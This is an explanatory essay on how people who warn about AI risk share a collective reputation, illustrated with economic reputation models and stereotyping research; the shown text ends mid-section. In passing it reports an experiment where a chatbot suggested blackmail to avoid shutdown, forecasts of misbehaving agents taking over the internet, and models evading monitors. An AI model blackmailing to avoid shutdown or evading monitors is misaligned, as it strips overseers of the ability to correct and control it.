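# The shared reputation of people who warn about AI risk

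## Who warns about AI risk, and what it would mean for them to share a reputation

Scientists, company executives, safety researchers and street protesters have all warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many of them think it could kill everyone. They belong to no common organisation, disagree about most of the important practical questions, and in some cases often criticise one another. Politicians, journalists and rival technologists still tend to talk about them as one camp, usually called "AI doomers". If audiences judge them together, they share a reputation that no member controls, and one person's reckless statement can lower the credibility of people who never agreed with it.

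The group has grown considerably in recent times. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar warnings that current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made over the next three days. By that weekend the heads of the largest AI companies were endorsing slower development. The people who might share a reputation now include a Nobel laureate, several billionaires and a man who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

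### Who they are

People who warn about AI risk differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they want done about it, and how they try to get it done.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for research on the neural networks behind today's AI, give the warnings much of their scientific weight. When the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10%, he said 10% was not unreasonable, but that the risk is very hard to estimate because humans have never made anything that might be smarter than they are. (The exchange appears in 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese news article whose summary changes the answer to "more than 10%".) Bengio gave no probability in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026). He described the dangers as real and imminent but the outcome as "not inevitable", and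 asked for licences like those for medicines and aircraft, compulsory liability insurance, international agreements, and proof of safety before a company trains or releases a system. Speeches and scientific authority are the usual tools, but in October 2026 Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* went further and urged worried employees to quit.

Company leaders are an unusual case because they build the technology they warn about. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave no overall probability of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he said that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He asked for outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at a global arrangement, and said explicitly that none of this means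 halting research. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within nine hours. Employees of these companies are often blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

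Evaluators test AI systems and check what companies say about them. Amodei gives the example of METR, a nonprofit whose staff would get access much like an employee's so that they could verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models. These groups mostly publish findings about particular systems, and their influence depends almost entirely on other people believing those findings. They arguably have the most to lose if someone else gives people who warn about AI risk a bad name. But not all research groups keep to a dry style. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control, now thinks the field needs communicators more than papers, and tells strangers in bars and airports that "we might all die".

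That remark comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), which also describes the policy and advocacy groups. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. It has since funded 30 media projects and gathered signatures for a declaration calling for human control and company accountability. Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader both endorsed the declaration, though such allies may not share the institute's worst fears. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular YouTube creators to cover the risk. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for ControlAI's own channel across 2025 and early 2026.

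The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the more pessimistic groups that warn about AI risk. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their tactics are conventional. They write, give interviews and talk to officials.

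PauseAI and Stop AI hold public protests. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in 2023, wants to halt "dangerous frontier AI" and keeps to lawful protest and lobbying. Two former participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to engage in civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The pair founded Stop AI in 2024 and protested at OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went to jail for it. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

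A person's position on one of these scales does little to predict their position on the others. Hubinger's estimate of extinction is at least as high as the one Hinton called reasonable, yet Hubinger works at a company that builds frontier models, and Hinton left Google citing his fears. MIRI's leaders are far more pessimistic than either and have made their case without getting arrested. PauseAI and Stop AI fell out over tactics, not over the danger. Calling someone "extreme" is therefore not very useful unless you say on which scale.

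What counts as extreme also changes over time. An extreme claim here means one far from what most of the group endorses at the time, and it may well be true. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Three years later he was asking for a slowdown himself. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

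### What "AI doomer" covers

Part of the trouble is that the label "doomer" covers at least three beliefs. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page by a volunteer education project, distinguishes them. Some people think AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, a view that is common among AI researchers and shared by several heads of AI companies. Others, among them Yudkowsky and his colleagues, think extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. The third belief is that extinction is inevitable and nobody should bother trying to prevent it. "Doomer" often means this kind of fatalism in discussions of climate change, but few people who worry about AI are fatalists.

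Outsiders easily confuse these meanings. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), a magazine article, describes Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as leaders of a camp that is tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares had said that there was no time left for adequate technical safeguards, and that what remained was to raise the alarm. His view is bleak, but he has not given up if he is still raising the alarm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) similarly treats the MIRI book and "AI 2027", a detailed story by Daniel Kokotajlo and others about how AI might take over, as asserting that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The book's title invites that reading, but "AI 2027" is a scenario, which can describe one dangerous path without implying that it is nearly certain.

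People in the field trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, but these numbers do not settle who counts as a doomer. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and gave a figure of about 15%. That is higher than the 10% Hinton would not call unreasonable, although he was answering about a single decade and people who quote a p(doom) often leave the period open. The writer Rob Bensinger has proposed names for different ranges: "fractionalists" below 2%, "wary" from 2 to 20%, "alarmed" from 20 to 80%, and "grim" above 80%. None of them has caught on.

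Hardly any of the people who warn about AI risk call themselves doomers. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard a member do so. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, acknowledges that many prefer to be called safety advocates but calls them doomers throughout, presumably because readers know the word. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, written from inside the community, argues that people think less clearly once an opinion about the future becomes part of their identity.

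In January 2026, Amodei criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for its exaggerated language, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported. In September he wrote that Anthropic is itself accused of "doomerism" for its warnings.

### A fishery and a good name

Three terms from economics make the worry about a shared reputation more precise. A reputation is what an audience believes about someone based on past conduct, and uses to decide how far to trust them next time. A collective reputation is a belief about a group that the audience forms from what some members have done and applies to members it knows little about. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in a decision, for which the person who acts neither pays nor is paid.

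Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground. An extra day at sea earns a boat $1,000, but it depletes the stock and costs the fleet $3,000 in later catches, or $300 a boat. The skipper who goes out nets $700. The other nine lose $2,700 between them, and that loss is the externality. If all ten skippers do the same, each gains $1,000 and loses $3,000, even though each made the most profitable choice for himself.

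The fishing ground is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out, and whatever one user takes or spoils is gone for the rest. It is equally hard to stop people from using a public good, such as a lighthouse, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

A shared reputation is like a lighthouse in some ways and a fishery in others. Many advocates can rely on the public's trust at once without using it up, just as many ships can use the same lighthouse. But any one of them can damage that trust, and nobody needs a licence to warn about AI. The problem is probably more like polluting a fishery than overfishing it.

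Benefits can spread in the same way. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, discusses the neighbouring field of AI ethics, whose researchers work on present harms such as bias and often complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from those harms. They are right if the supply of attention is fixed, but AI ethics may gain if warnings about extinction make people care more about AI in general. Häggström cites an experiment in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured support for causes, and a person can support a cause while distrusting its advocates.

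A reputation exists only in the minds of an audience, unlike a fish stock, which shrinks when overfished whether or not anyone is watching. One advocate's conduct can therefore hurt another only if the audience puts them in the same category and then changes its opinion of that category. When that happens, the advocates share a reputation commons, which economists often analyze with a model Jean Tirole published in 1996. It need not happen with every audience. A voter who has watched one video on AI risk may have trouble distinguishing METR from Stop AI, but a Senate aide who has met people from both may find it easy.

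### The question, and four answers to it

Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel on YouTube, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. By his own account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the video reached 10 million views.

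Those views went to Spartz's channel. If some viewers later felt that the title had oversold the experiment, their distrust could have spread from Spartz to the scientists who ran it, or to someone asking a legislator for a modest rule on reporting incidents. A spillover is a gain or loss of trust that falls on someone who neither did nor endorsed the act that caused it. It is only a guess that one occurred here. Spillovers are hard to detect because, unlike views, which can be counted within days, lost trust shows up late, if at all, and can rarely be traced to a cause. The question is whether such losses are real, and whether they are large enough to matter compared with the benefits of the attention.

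Those who favour restraint say that extreme claims damage the credibility of everyone who warns about AI risk. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who warns about many of AI's other dangers, fears a boy-who-cried-wolf outcome. This view holds only if audiences see the advocates as a group and trust all of them less when one makes an extreme claim, and if that loss of trust outweighs the benefit of the extra attention.

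The argument for candour is that hedging and disowning allies also damage the group. Coxon complained that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. For this to damage the group, audiences would have to notice that what advocates say differs from what they believe, and hold it against others besides the person who hedged.

Extremists may also help moderates (people who warn about AI but make less certain claims or smaller demands) by making them look reasonable. Researchers who study social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for any change that extremists cause in support for moderates, good or bad. Extremists help only if audiences can tell the two groups apart and like the moderates better for the comparison.

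The label may instead come from opponents who would apply it to anyone who wanted to regulate AI. Some advocates suspect this of the political groups that use it. If so, careful speakers would be grouped with careless ones whatever they said, and restraint would help them very little.

These answers cannot all be right about the same audience at the same time. The argument for restraint depends on the public lumping the advocates together, while the argument from contrast depends on the public being able to tell them apart. Elmore has had some experience of being lumped together with others. In April 2026, reporters wanted her to account for an attack on Altman's home because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. She expects this to happen less as the public learns more, and told Goldman that people will find it "not so easy to paint" everyone with one brush.

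## How economists model a reputation that belongs to a group

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993), the working paper behind Tirole's 1996 article, models group reputation when outsiders can observe each member's conduct only in part. Its main examples are corrupt officials and firms that sell shoddy goods, but the argument applies to any group observed in this way. Partial observation matters because an audience that knew every advocate's full record would have no reason to judge any of them by the others' conduct, while an audience that knew nobody's record would give no advocate a personal reason to be careful.

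### Trust on an incomplete record

In the model, a "principal" decides how far to trust an "agent". She can offer the agent a sensitive task or a safe one. Her payoff from the sensitive task is H if the agent behaves honestly and D if the agent cheats, and her payoffs from the safe task are h and d. H is the best of the four payoffs and D the worst, so she should offer the sensitive task only to an agent she trusts. For example, the principal might be a legislative aide and the agent an advocate with a warning about AI. The aide would be offering the sensitive task if she drafted a bill based on the warning, and the safe task if she asked for a second briefing.

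Honest agents never cheat, dishonest agents always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it pays. The principal cannot tell which kind of agent she has met, but she knows how common each kind is. If the agent has cheated before, she has some chance, x, of finding out. An honest agent therefore looks the same to her as one whose past cheating she has not discovered.

Let p be the probability that an agent with a clean record will behave honestly. On average the sensitive task is worth pH + (1 − p)D to the principal, and the safe task is worth ph + (1 − p)d. She does at least as well with the sensitive task if p(H − h) ≥ (1 − p)(d − D), or

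p/(1 − p) ≥ (d − D)/(H − h).

The left side is the odds that the agent will behave. The right side is her loss from trusting a cheat divided by her gain from trusting an honest agent. She needs better odds when misplaced trust can do more harm.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let H = 10, h = 6, d = 2 and D = −6. Misplaced trust costs the principal 8 and well-placed trust gains her 4, so she needs odds of two to one, which means p must be at least 2/3. Suppose she learns about 30% of offenders, and that 75 members of a group of 100 are sound. Of the other 25, she knows about 7.5 on average, and 17.5 look clean. A clean-looking member is therefore sound with probability 75/92.5, or about 0.81, and she trusts a newcomer from this group. If only 55 members are sound, the same sum gives 55/86.5, or about 0.64, and she does not. The newcomer's own record is equally blank in both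 groups. The break-even point is a group in which about 58% are sound. (Tirole's own formula gives slightly lower probabilities, because some dishonest agents have only just arrived and have not cheated yet.)

If the principal instead learns about 90% of offenders, a clean-looking member is sound with probability 0.97 in the better group and 0.92 in the worse one, and she trusts both. If she learns about all of them, a clean record proves that the member is sound, and the group's average no longer matters. This is why Tirole ties collective reputation to imperfect visibility. It also suggests that a shared reputation matters most for the advocates the audience knows least, and hardly at all for someone like Geoffrey Hinton, whose record is easy to look up.

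Poor visibility also affects the agents' behavior. Suppose the group of 100 has 55 honest members, 20 opportunists and 25 dishonest members. Cheating gains an opportunist 1 each period, the sensitive task is worth 4 more to an agent than the safe one, and an opportunist values next period's payoffs at 90% of this period's. If principals trust clean records, an opportunist who cheats gains 1 but loses an expected 0.3 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.08. Behaving honestly pays slightly more, so 75 members do. If principals expect the worst and offer everyone the safe task, a clean record earns nothing, so the opportunists cheat and only 55 members behave honestly. Either expectation proves correct, so the same group can end up in either position.

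### How a scandal can outlast the people who caused it

Tirole then considers a trusted group in which the temptation to cheat is briefly so strong that every opportunist gives in, and then returns to normal. The opportunists now have an offence on their records. In this version of the model, a second offence is no more likely to expose them than the first was, so they go on cheating because they have no clean record left to protect.

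In the illustration, distrust continues after everyone who took part in the original scandal has gone. Each period, 2% of members leave and newcomers of the same mix replace them. Even if every new opportunist behaved, the sound share would not pass the break-even point until the tenth period, so a clean record would earn a newcomer nothing for nine periods. Cheating through those nine periods is worth about 6.1 in today's terms, while a clean record could be worth at most about 4.6 afterwards. The newcomer therefore cheats, as do the next period's newcomers, who face the same choice, and the sound share never recovers.

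A short crackdown does not help. If the authorities made cheating unprofitable for one period, newcomers would still face eight unrewarding periods, and cheating through them would be worth 5.7, against at most 5.2 for staying clean. Tirole presents this as an example rather than a general law. If turnover is fast enough, suspicion ends before newcomers give up on earning a good reputation, and the group recovers.

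The trap is permanent only if newcomers respond to undeserved distrust by behaving badly. That seems plausible for customs officers but less so for people who take up AI safety because they are frightened. If newcomers behave well regardless, they still inherit suspicion, but it wears off. In the illustration this takes ten periods, a delay that would still hurt someone whose bill is up for a vote this year.

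Tirole's model also leaves open which of the two outcomes a group will reach when both are possible. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, removed much of that ambiguity by letting the cost of good conduct drift at random. When the cost is low enough, everyone who can behave well does so, and when it is high enough, nobody does. Because the cost might always drift to either extreme, there is a limit to what people can reasonably expect in between, and under his assumptions only one pattern of behaviour is possible. Members behave well if the cost is below a threshold, which is higher for a group that already has a good reputation.

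A well-regarded group can therefore keep its standards under conditions in which a distrusted group would not try to, and conditions may have to improve a great deal before a distrusted group's members change. Levin's example is medical malpractice. If patients believe that only careless doctors are sued, a lawsuit is ruinous and doctors work hard to avoid one. Patients who think every doctor gets sued learn little from another lawsuit. By the same reasoning, an audience that already expects every "doomer" to exaggerate will hardly punish one who does.

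### Reputation as a shared stock

Tirole's agents have their own records, but most of Washington's apple growers do not, because shoppers cannot trace a disappointing apple to an orchard. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) models the growers' reputation as a common stock, like a fishery. A grower depletes it by selling poor apples at prices that earlier, better apples made possible. The state's grading system rewarded colour, shape and size but mostly ignored taste, and by the time Winfree and McCluskey wrote, growers were selling apples for less than they cost to produce.

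A simplified version of their model shows why each grower takes too little care. Let R be the group's reputation and q the care that a member takes. R changes at the rate g(average q − R), so it moves towards the group's average care at a speed g that depends on how quickly the audience learns. Each of N members gains bR a year from the reputation, pays cq²/2 for care, and discounts future gains at a rate r.

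One member's extra care raises the average by only 1/N as much, and so adds g/N to the growth of R. Each unit added to R then fades at rate g as newer conduct replaces it in the audience's memory. The member also discounts at rate r, so a unit of R is worth b/(r + g) to each member. Extra care therefore brings the person who takes it gb/(N(r + g)), and costs cq. Setting the two equal gives the care each member takes when acting alone:

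q = gb/(cN(r + g)).

If the members agree on a common standard, they count the benefit to all N of them, and the care they choose is N times as great:

q = gb/(c(r + g)).

Ten advocates acting separately would each take a tenth of the care that would suit them all.

The discount rate appears in the denominator of both formulas, so anything that shortens the future reduces care whether or not members coordinate. With g = 0.5 and an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year, someone who sees a 45% annual risk of a catastrophe that ends everything should add that risk to the rate. This raises r to 50% and cuts both levels of care by 45%. The people most worried about AI would then have the least reason to protect the group's reputation, because they are the least likely to expect to be around to benefit from it. They could reasonably reply that trust is worth more when the next two years decide everything.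 Doubling b would more than cancel the fall.

Winfree and McCluskey's own solution differs from this simple one because they assume that each grower expects the others to adjust their quality to the group's reputation. A grower whose quality slips would therefore expect the others' quality to fall too, which would hurt that grower in turn. With the same linear gains and costs, care is then gb/(c(g + rN)). The table compares the results for ten members, in units of b/c.

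| | r = 5% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Members coordinate | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Each acts alone and takes the others' care as fixed | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Each acts alone and expects the others to follow the group's reputation | 0.50 | 0.09 |

If growers expect others to follow them, patient ones take far more care than the simple formula gives, and with no discounting at all the size of the group stops mattering. But impatience then reduces care much more, by 82%. The expectation is not obviously justified. Winfree and McCluskey derive it from the equality of quality and reputation once the market has settled, but two quantities can be equal at one point without moving together around it. The safer conclusion is that impatience lowers care in every case but makes free-riding worse only if members expect to be followed. Their care then drops from 55% of the coordinated level to 18%, while members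 who take the others' care as fixed supply a tenth of that level at either discount rate.

One proposed remedy is a minimum quality standard, which would leave every apple grower better off. Another is for the growers to threaten to lower their own quality for a while if anyone cheats. That threat is awkward even for apple growers, because buyers remember the bad season after it ends. Among advocates, it would mean that when one person exaggerated, the others would exaggerate too as punishment.

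### The average, the weakest link and the loudest voice

In the models described so far, a group's standing follows its average member. Many shared goods work differently, and Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named two such cases. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when a sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, as when only one laboratory needs to find a cure.

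A group's reputation can fall anywhere between the average and the weakest link. Fourie (2026), in *A Gate-and-Menu Theory of Collective Tourism Brand Value*, models how a country looks to people deciding whether to visit. An unsafe city or a ruined landmark puts them off the whole country, even regions with neither problem. His formula gives extra weight to the worst element, but the other elements still count. It can also give more weight to elements that visitors notice more. He then converts the result into a reputation using the formula from the illustration above.

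Suppose nine advocates each behave well 90% of the time and a tenth advocate does so 20% of the time. If the audience again learns about 30% of offenders, the group's standing depends heavily on how the audience combines its judgments of the ten advocates.

| How the audience forms its view | Group's conduct | Trust in a member with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Extra weight on the worst (harmonic mean) | 0.67 | 0.74 |
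| Half of all attention on the worst member | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Worst member only | 0.20 | 0.26 |

With the earlier threshold of 2/3, the principal trusts this group in the first two rows and distrusts it in the last two, although the members' conduct is the same in every row. A legislative aide who reads everyone's reports may come close to averaging. Voters who know the group from the news probably give most weight to whoever gets the most coverage, and that person may not be the worst behaved. If the most prominent member is also the most careful, this weighting makes the whole group look better than it is.

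The rule also affects how hard people try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding under a weakest-link rule, where anyone who slacks can lower the total, and the most under best-shot. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. The result is less reassuring for a movement than for a laboratory group, because one member who doesn't value the group's standing, or who values something else more, can set the level for everyone, and then the others' extra care makes no difference.

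When attention determines how much each member affects the group's reputation, a member's share of that attention replaces the 1/N in the simple formula. In a group of ten, someone who gets half the attention has five times the private incentive to be careful that they would have under equal shares. So the most famous advocates should be the most careful, unless being careful loses them attention. It often does, as Drew Spartz found with his "murder" title.

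### When a shared name improves conduct

A shared reputation can work despite free-riding, as it does for Champagne, which sells wine from thousands of growers under one name. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) uses the example of a limousine company with two drivers, whose customers read reviews before they ride. The company can publish the reviews with or without the drivers' names. If the reviews are named, a driver with perfect reviews has little to gain from one more good ride and may put in less effort, while a driver with terrible reviews may give up. When customers cannot tell whose reviews they are reading, their opinion of either driver stays away from the extremes, so both drivers still have a reason to do the next ride well.

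Each driver is also tempted to let the other earn the good reviews. This temptation weakens incentives mostly in the long run, while the protection against coasting works in the short run, so a shared name gives stronger incentives if the drivers are impatient enough. The stock model implies nearly the opposite about people who expect the world to end soon. The results differ because the stock model assumes that another unit of reputation is always worth the same amount, which rules out coasting from the start. Which model fits an advocate better depends on whether the advocate's name is already so good, or so bad, that one more careful statement would hardly change it. A little-known researcher's name is neither, so this argument hardly applies to them.

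Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, found a different benefit of a shared reputation in markets where buyers sometimes discover that a product is good but never that it is bad. Wine critics, for example, tend to publish only praise. Free riders lower what buyers expect of any bottle without a review. That makes a good review more valuable, so producers who can make good wine cheaply work harder to get one. Total quality can be higher than if everyone sold under their own name. But the best producers gain least from sharing a name and would rather leave, so the group tends to break up unless it pays them to stay. One way to do this is to charge every member a fee and return the money as bonuses on top of the market price.

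An AI evaluator such as METR is in roughly the position of the good winemaker. If audiences expect little of people who warn about AI, a METR finding that holds up will stand out more, but METR might reasonably prefer not to be grouped with them. There is also no club that would pay METR to stay in the group.

Pooling can also help outsiders judge someone whose work affects every member. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) shows that combining quality signals from several local markets gives buyers more information about a "global player", such as a franchisor, but also tempts local operators to free-ride. The people who warn about AI have no franchisor, and although some share funders, few voters could name one.

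### When the product is a warning

Officials, journalists and voters fit the role of the buyers in these models fairly well. They have to decide whom to believe, they see only part of anyone's record, and they fill the gaps with what they think of the group. It is harder to say what counts as cheating. In Tirole's model, cheats take a private gain at the principal's expense. Overselling an experiment in a video title to win views comes fairly close. But someone who sincerely tells a senator that AI will almost certainly kill everyone is not cheating in any ordinary sense, and if the claim is true, the senator does best to trust it.

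The audience may still count the claim as an offence, because it sounds absurd and nobody can check it yet. Other advocates then lose trust just as they would after a lie, though the cause is the audience's mistake. "Care" in the formulas therefore has to mean honesty and accuracy. If it meant sounding mild, members who agreed to take more care might all become more credible while telling the public less of what they know.

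Professional advisers are tempted to be too cautious even when only their own reputations are at stake. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) models an adviser who can recommend a risky project or a safe course. Safe advice reveals nothing about the adviser's ability, so it doesn't change their reputation, while recommending a borderline risky project lowers it on average. Advisers who care about their careers therefore recommend too few risky projects. If warning of a catastrophe resembles risky advice, concern for their own reputations already leads people to understate the danger, and concern for the group's reputation would probably make them understate it more. Some neglect of the group's reputation might even do good by offsetting the excess caution.

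If someone correctly predicts human extinction by 2030, nobody will be left to give them credit. If humanity survives, the prediction looks like a false alarm, even if the warning led governments to prevent the disaster. The largest claims therefore fit Tirole's setting, where audiences hear only bad news about a record. Smaller claims can be publicly confirmed, such as a researcher's prediction that a particular model will evade its monitors.

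The comparison with a fishery fails most clearly when a warning proves accurate, because an accurate warning makes later ones easier to believe, even from other people, while fishing never adds to the stock. Winfree and McCluskey's growers likewise improve their shared reputation whenever they sell better apples than buyers expected. Fish also recover if every boat stays in port, but a group that stops issuing warnings gives its audience nothing new to judge it by.

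The growers also all want roughly the same thing, a high price for apples, whereas advocates need different kinds of trust. For an evaluator such as METR, b is large. A protest group that hopes to win by disruption may not need officials to trust it, in which case its b is close to zero and, under the formula, it has almost no reason to be careful on the others' behalf. Groups like this would benefit least from an agreement on standards but would have to do the most to comply with it.

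Finally, the models take the group's membership as given. In Tirole's version for firms, customers see only the quality of the whole firm, and workers behave because the firm can fire them. PauseAI US removed two activists, who went on to found Stop AI, but people who call both groups "doomers" still group those activists with PauseAI US. A grower belongs to the Washington apple industry because of where the orchard is, but whether an advocate counts as a doomer depends on the listener, so the group's size, N, can be four for one audience and four thousand for another.

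## How the public and critics come to treat different people as one group

Listeners group advocates together for several reasons, not all of them mistaken. Extreme people are easier to remember than careful ones. Many advocates share funders, former employers and reading lists, so it is reasonable to infer something about one from another. Some political groups also benefit from the confusion and encourage it. The reason matters because a correction may persuade someone who has misremembered but probably won't persuade someone who is paid to say "doomer".

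### Why a few people stand for the rest

People tend to overestimate how common the extreme members of a group are, because they remember them better. In *From individual to group impressions*, Rothbart, Fulero and colleagues (1978) showed participants groups with the same proportion of unusual people but varied how unusual those people were. In one experiment they were either very tall or moderately tall, and in another they had committed either serious or minor crimes. Participants who had seen the more extreme versions later gave higher estimates of how many such people there had been. By the same logic, viewers who see one advocate say on television that everyone will die may later remember several advocates saying it.

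Those participants were judging strangers. Real audiences see the same few famous advocates repeatedly, which might strengthen the effect or might teach them that the same man is speaking each time. Someone who has met only one advocate has even less to go on. *First member heuristic*, a paper on how people judge a group from a single member, gives the example of a visitor from a distant country who happens to play tennis well. People who meet the visitor may conclude that everyone in that country is good at tennis.

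People also remember most easily whatever sets a group apart. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a model in which a person judging a group recalls only its most distinctive types of member, meaning those much more common inside the group than outside it, even if they are rare in both. Suppose 5% of people who warn about AI think extinction is nearly certain, against 0.1% of everyone else. That belief is 50 times as common inside the group. If 80% of the advocates and 60% of everyone else want independent testing of AI systems, the ratio is only 1.3. On this model, people judging the advocates would recall those who think extinction is nearly certain, even though 16 times as many advocates want testing.

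If public support for testing rises to 80%, the model implies that supporting it will no longer distinguish advocates from the public, and the stereotype of them will rest even more on beliefs the public has not adopted. Bordalo and colleagues also expect people to overreact to news that fits a stereotype and underreact to news that contradicts it. Another careful report from METR would then weaken the stereotype less than another prediction of doom would strengthen it.

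The best numbers on this kind of error come from American politics. *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) reports a March 2015 survey in which the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | Average guess | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Democrats in a union | 39.3% | 10.5% |
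| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Republicans from the South | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39.1% | 21.3% |

Respondents overestimated the size of every group, by 342% on average. Hostility toward the other party explains only part of this, since Democrats overestimated the stereotypical groups in their own party by 214%, compared with 306% among Republicans estimating the same groups.

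Ahler and Sood then tested experimentally whether the errors were genuine. Paying people for accurate answers did not help. Requiring their percentages to add up to 100 cut the average error by only about 2 points out of 23, and telling them how common each group was in the whole population seemed to make their answers slightly less accurate. Still, all eight average guesses fall between 29% and 42%, while the true shares run from 2% to 36%. Many respondents seem to have guessed "about a third" for any group they associated with a party. If so, listeners might overestimate the number of extreme advocates partly because such advocates are rare, and not only because they are extreme. Rothbart and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the true proportion was the same in both versions.

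For seven of the eight groups, the respondents who followed the news most closely had the most distorted picture. This counts against the view of Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who expects the public to tell advocates apart as it learns more. However, the finding is only a correlation, and following coverage of a group is different from meeting its members. Accurate information did help when Ahler and Sood gave it to people directly. In their two experiments, with 1,036 and 821 participants, partisans who were told the true figures for the other party came to see its supporters as less extreme and felt warmer towards them. Nobody has tried this with AI advocates while an opposing campaign supplied different figures.

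Uneven coverage can produce a similar distortion even in someone with a perfect memory. If 95 of 100 advocates put the chance of extinction at 10% and the other five put it at 95%, their average estimate is (95 × 10 + 5 × 95)/100, or about 14%. But if the five get half the coverage, the average estimate the audience hears is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 10, or about 53%. In general, that average is 10 + 85s, where s is the five's share of the coverage, so even a quarter of the coverage would raise it to about 31%.

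In the example, the audience thinks the group believes 53%, though no advocate does, because each of the five gets 19 times as much coverage as each of the others. This can happen without any journalist misquoting anyone. Real coverage can be even more lopsided. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views by late September 2026, more than any evaluator's technical report is likely to get. The calculation describes only what the audience thinks the group believes, not how people react to it. A voter who hears "53%" might distrust the whole group, or might just get frightened.

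### What a fair listener could conclude

One argument critics have for judging people who warn about AI risk as a group is that many of them are not independent of one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. People who came up through that system found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

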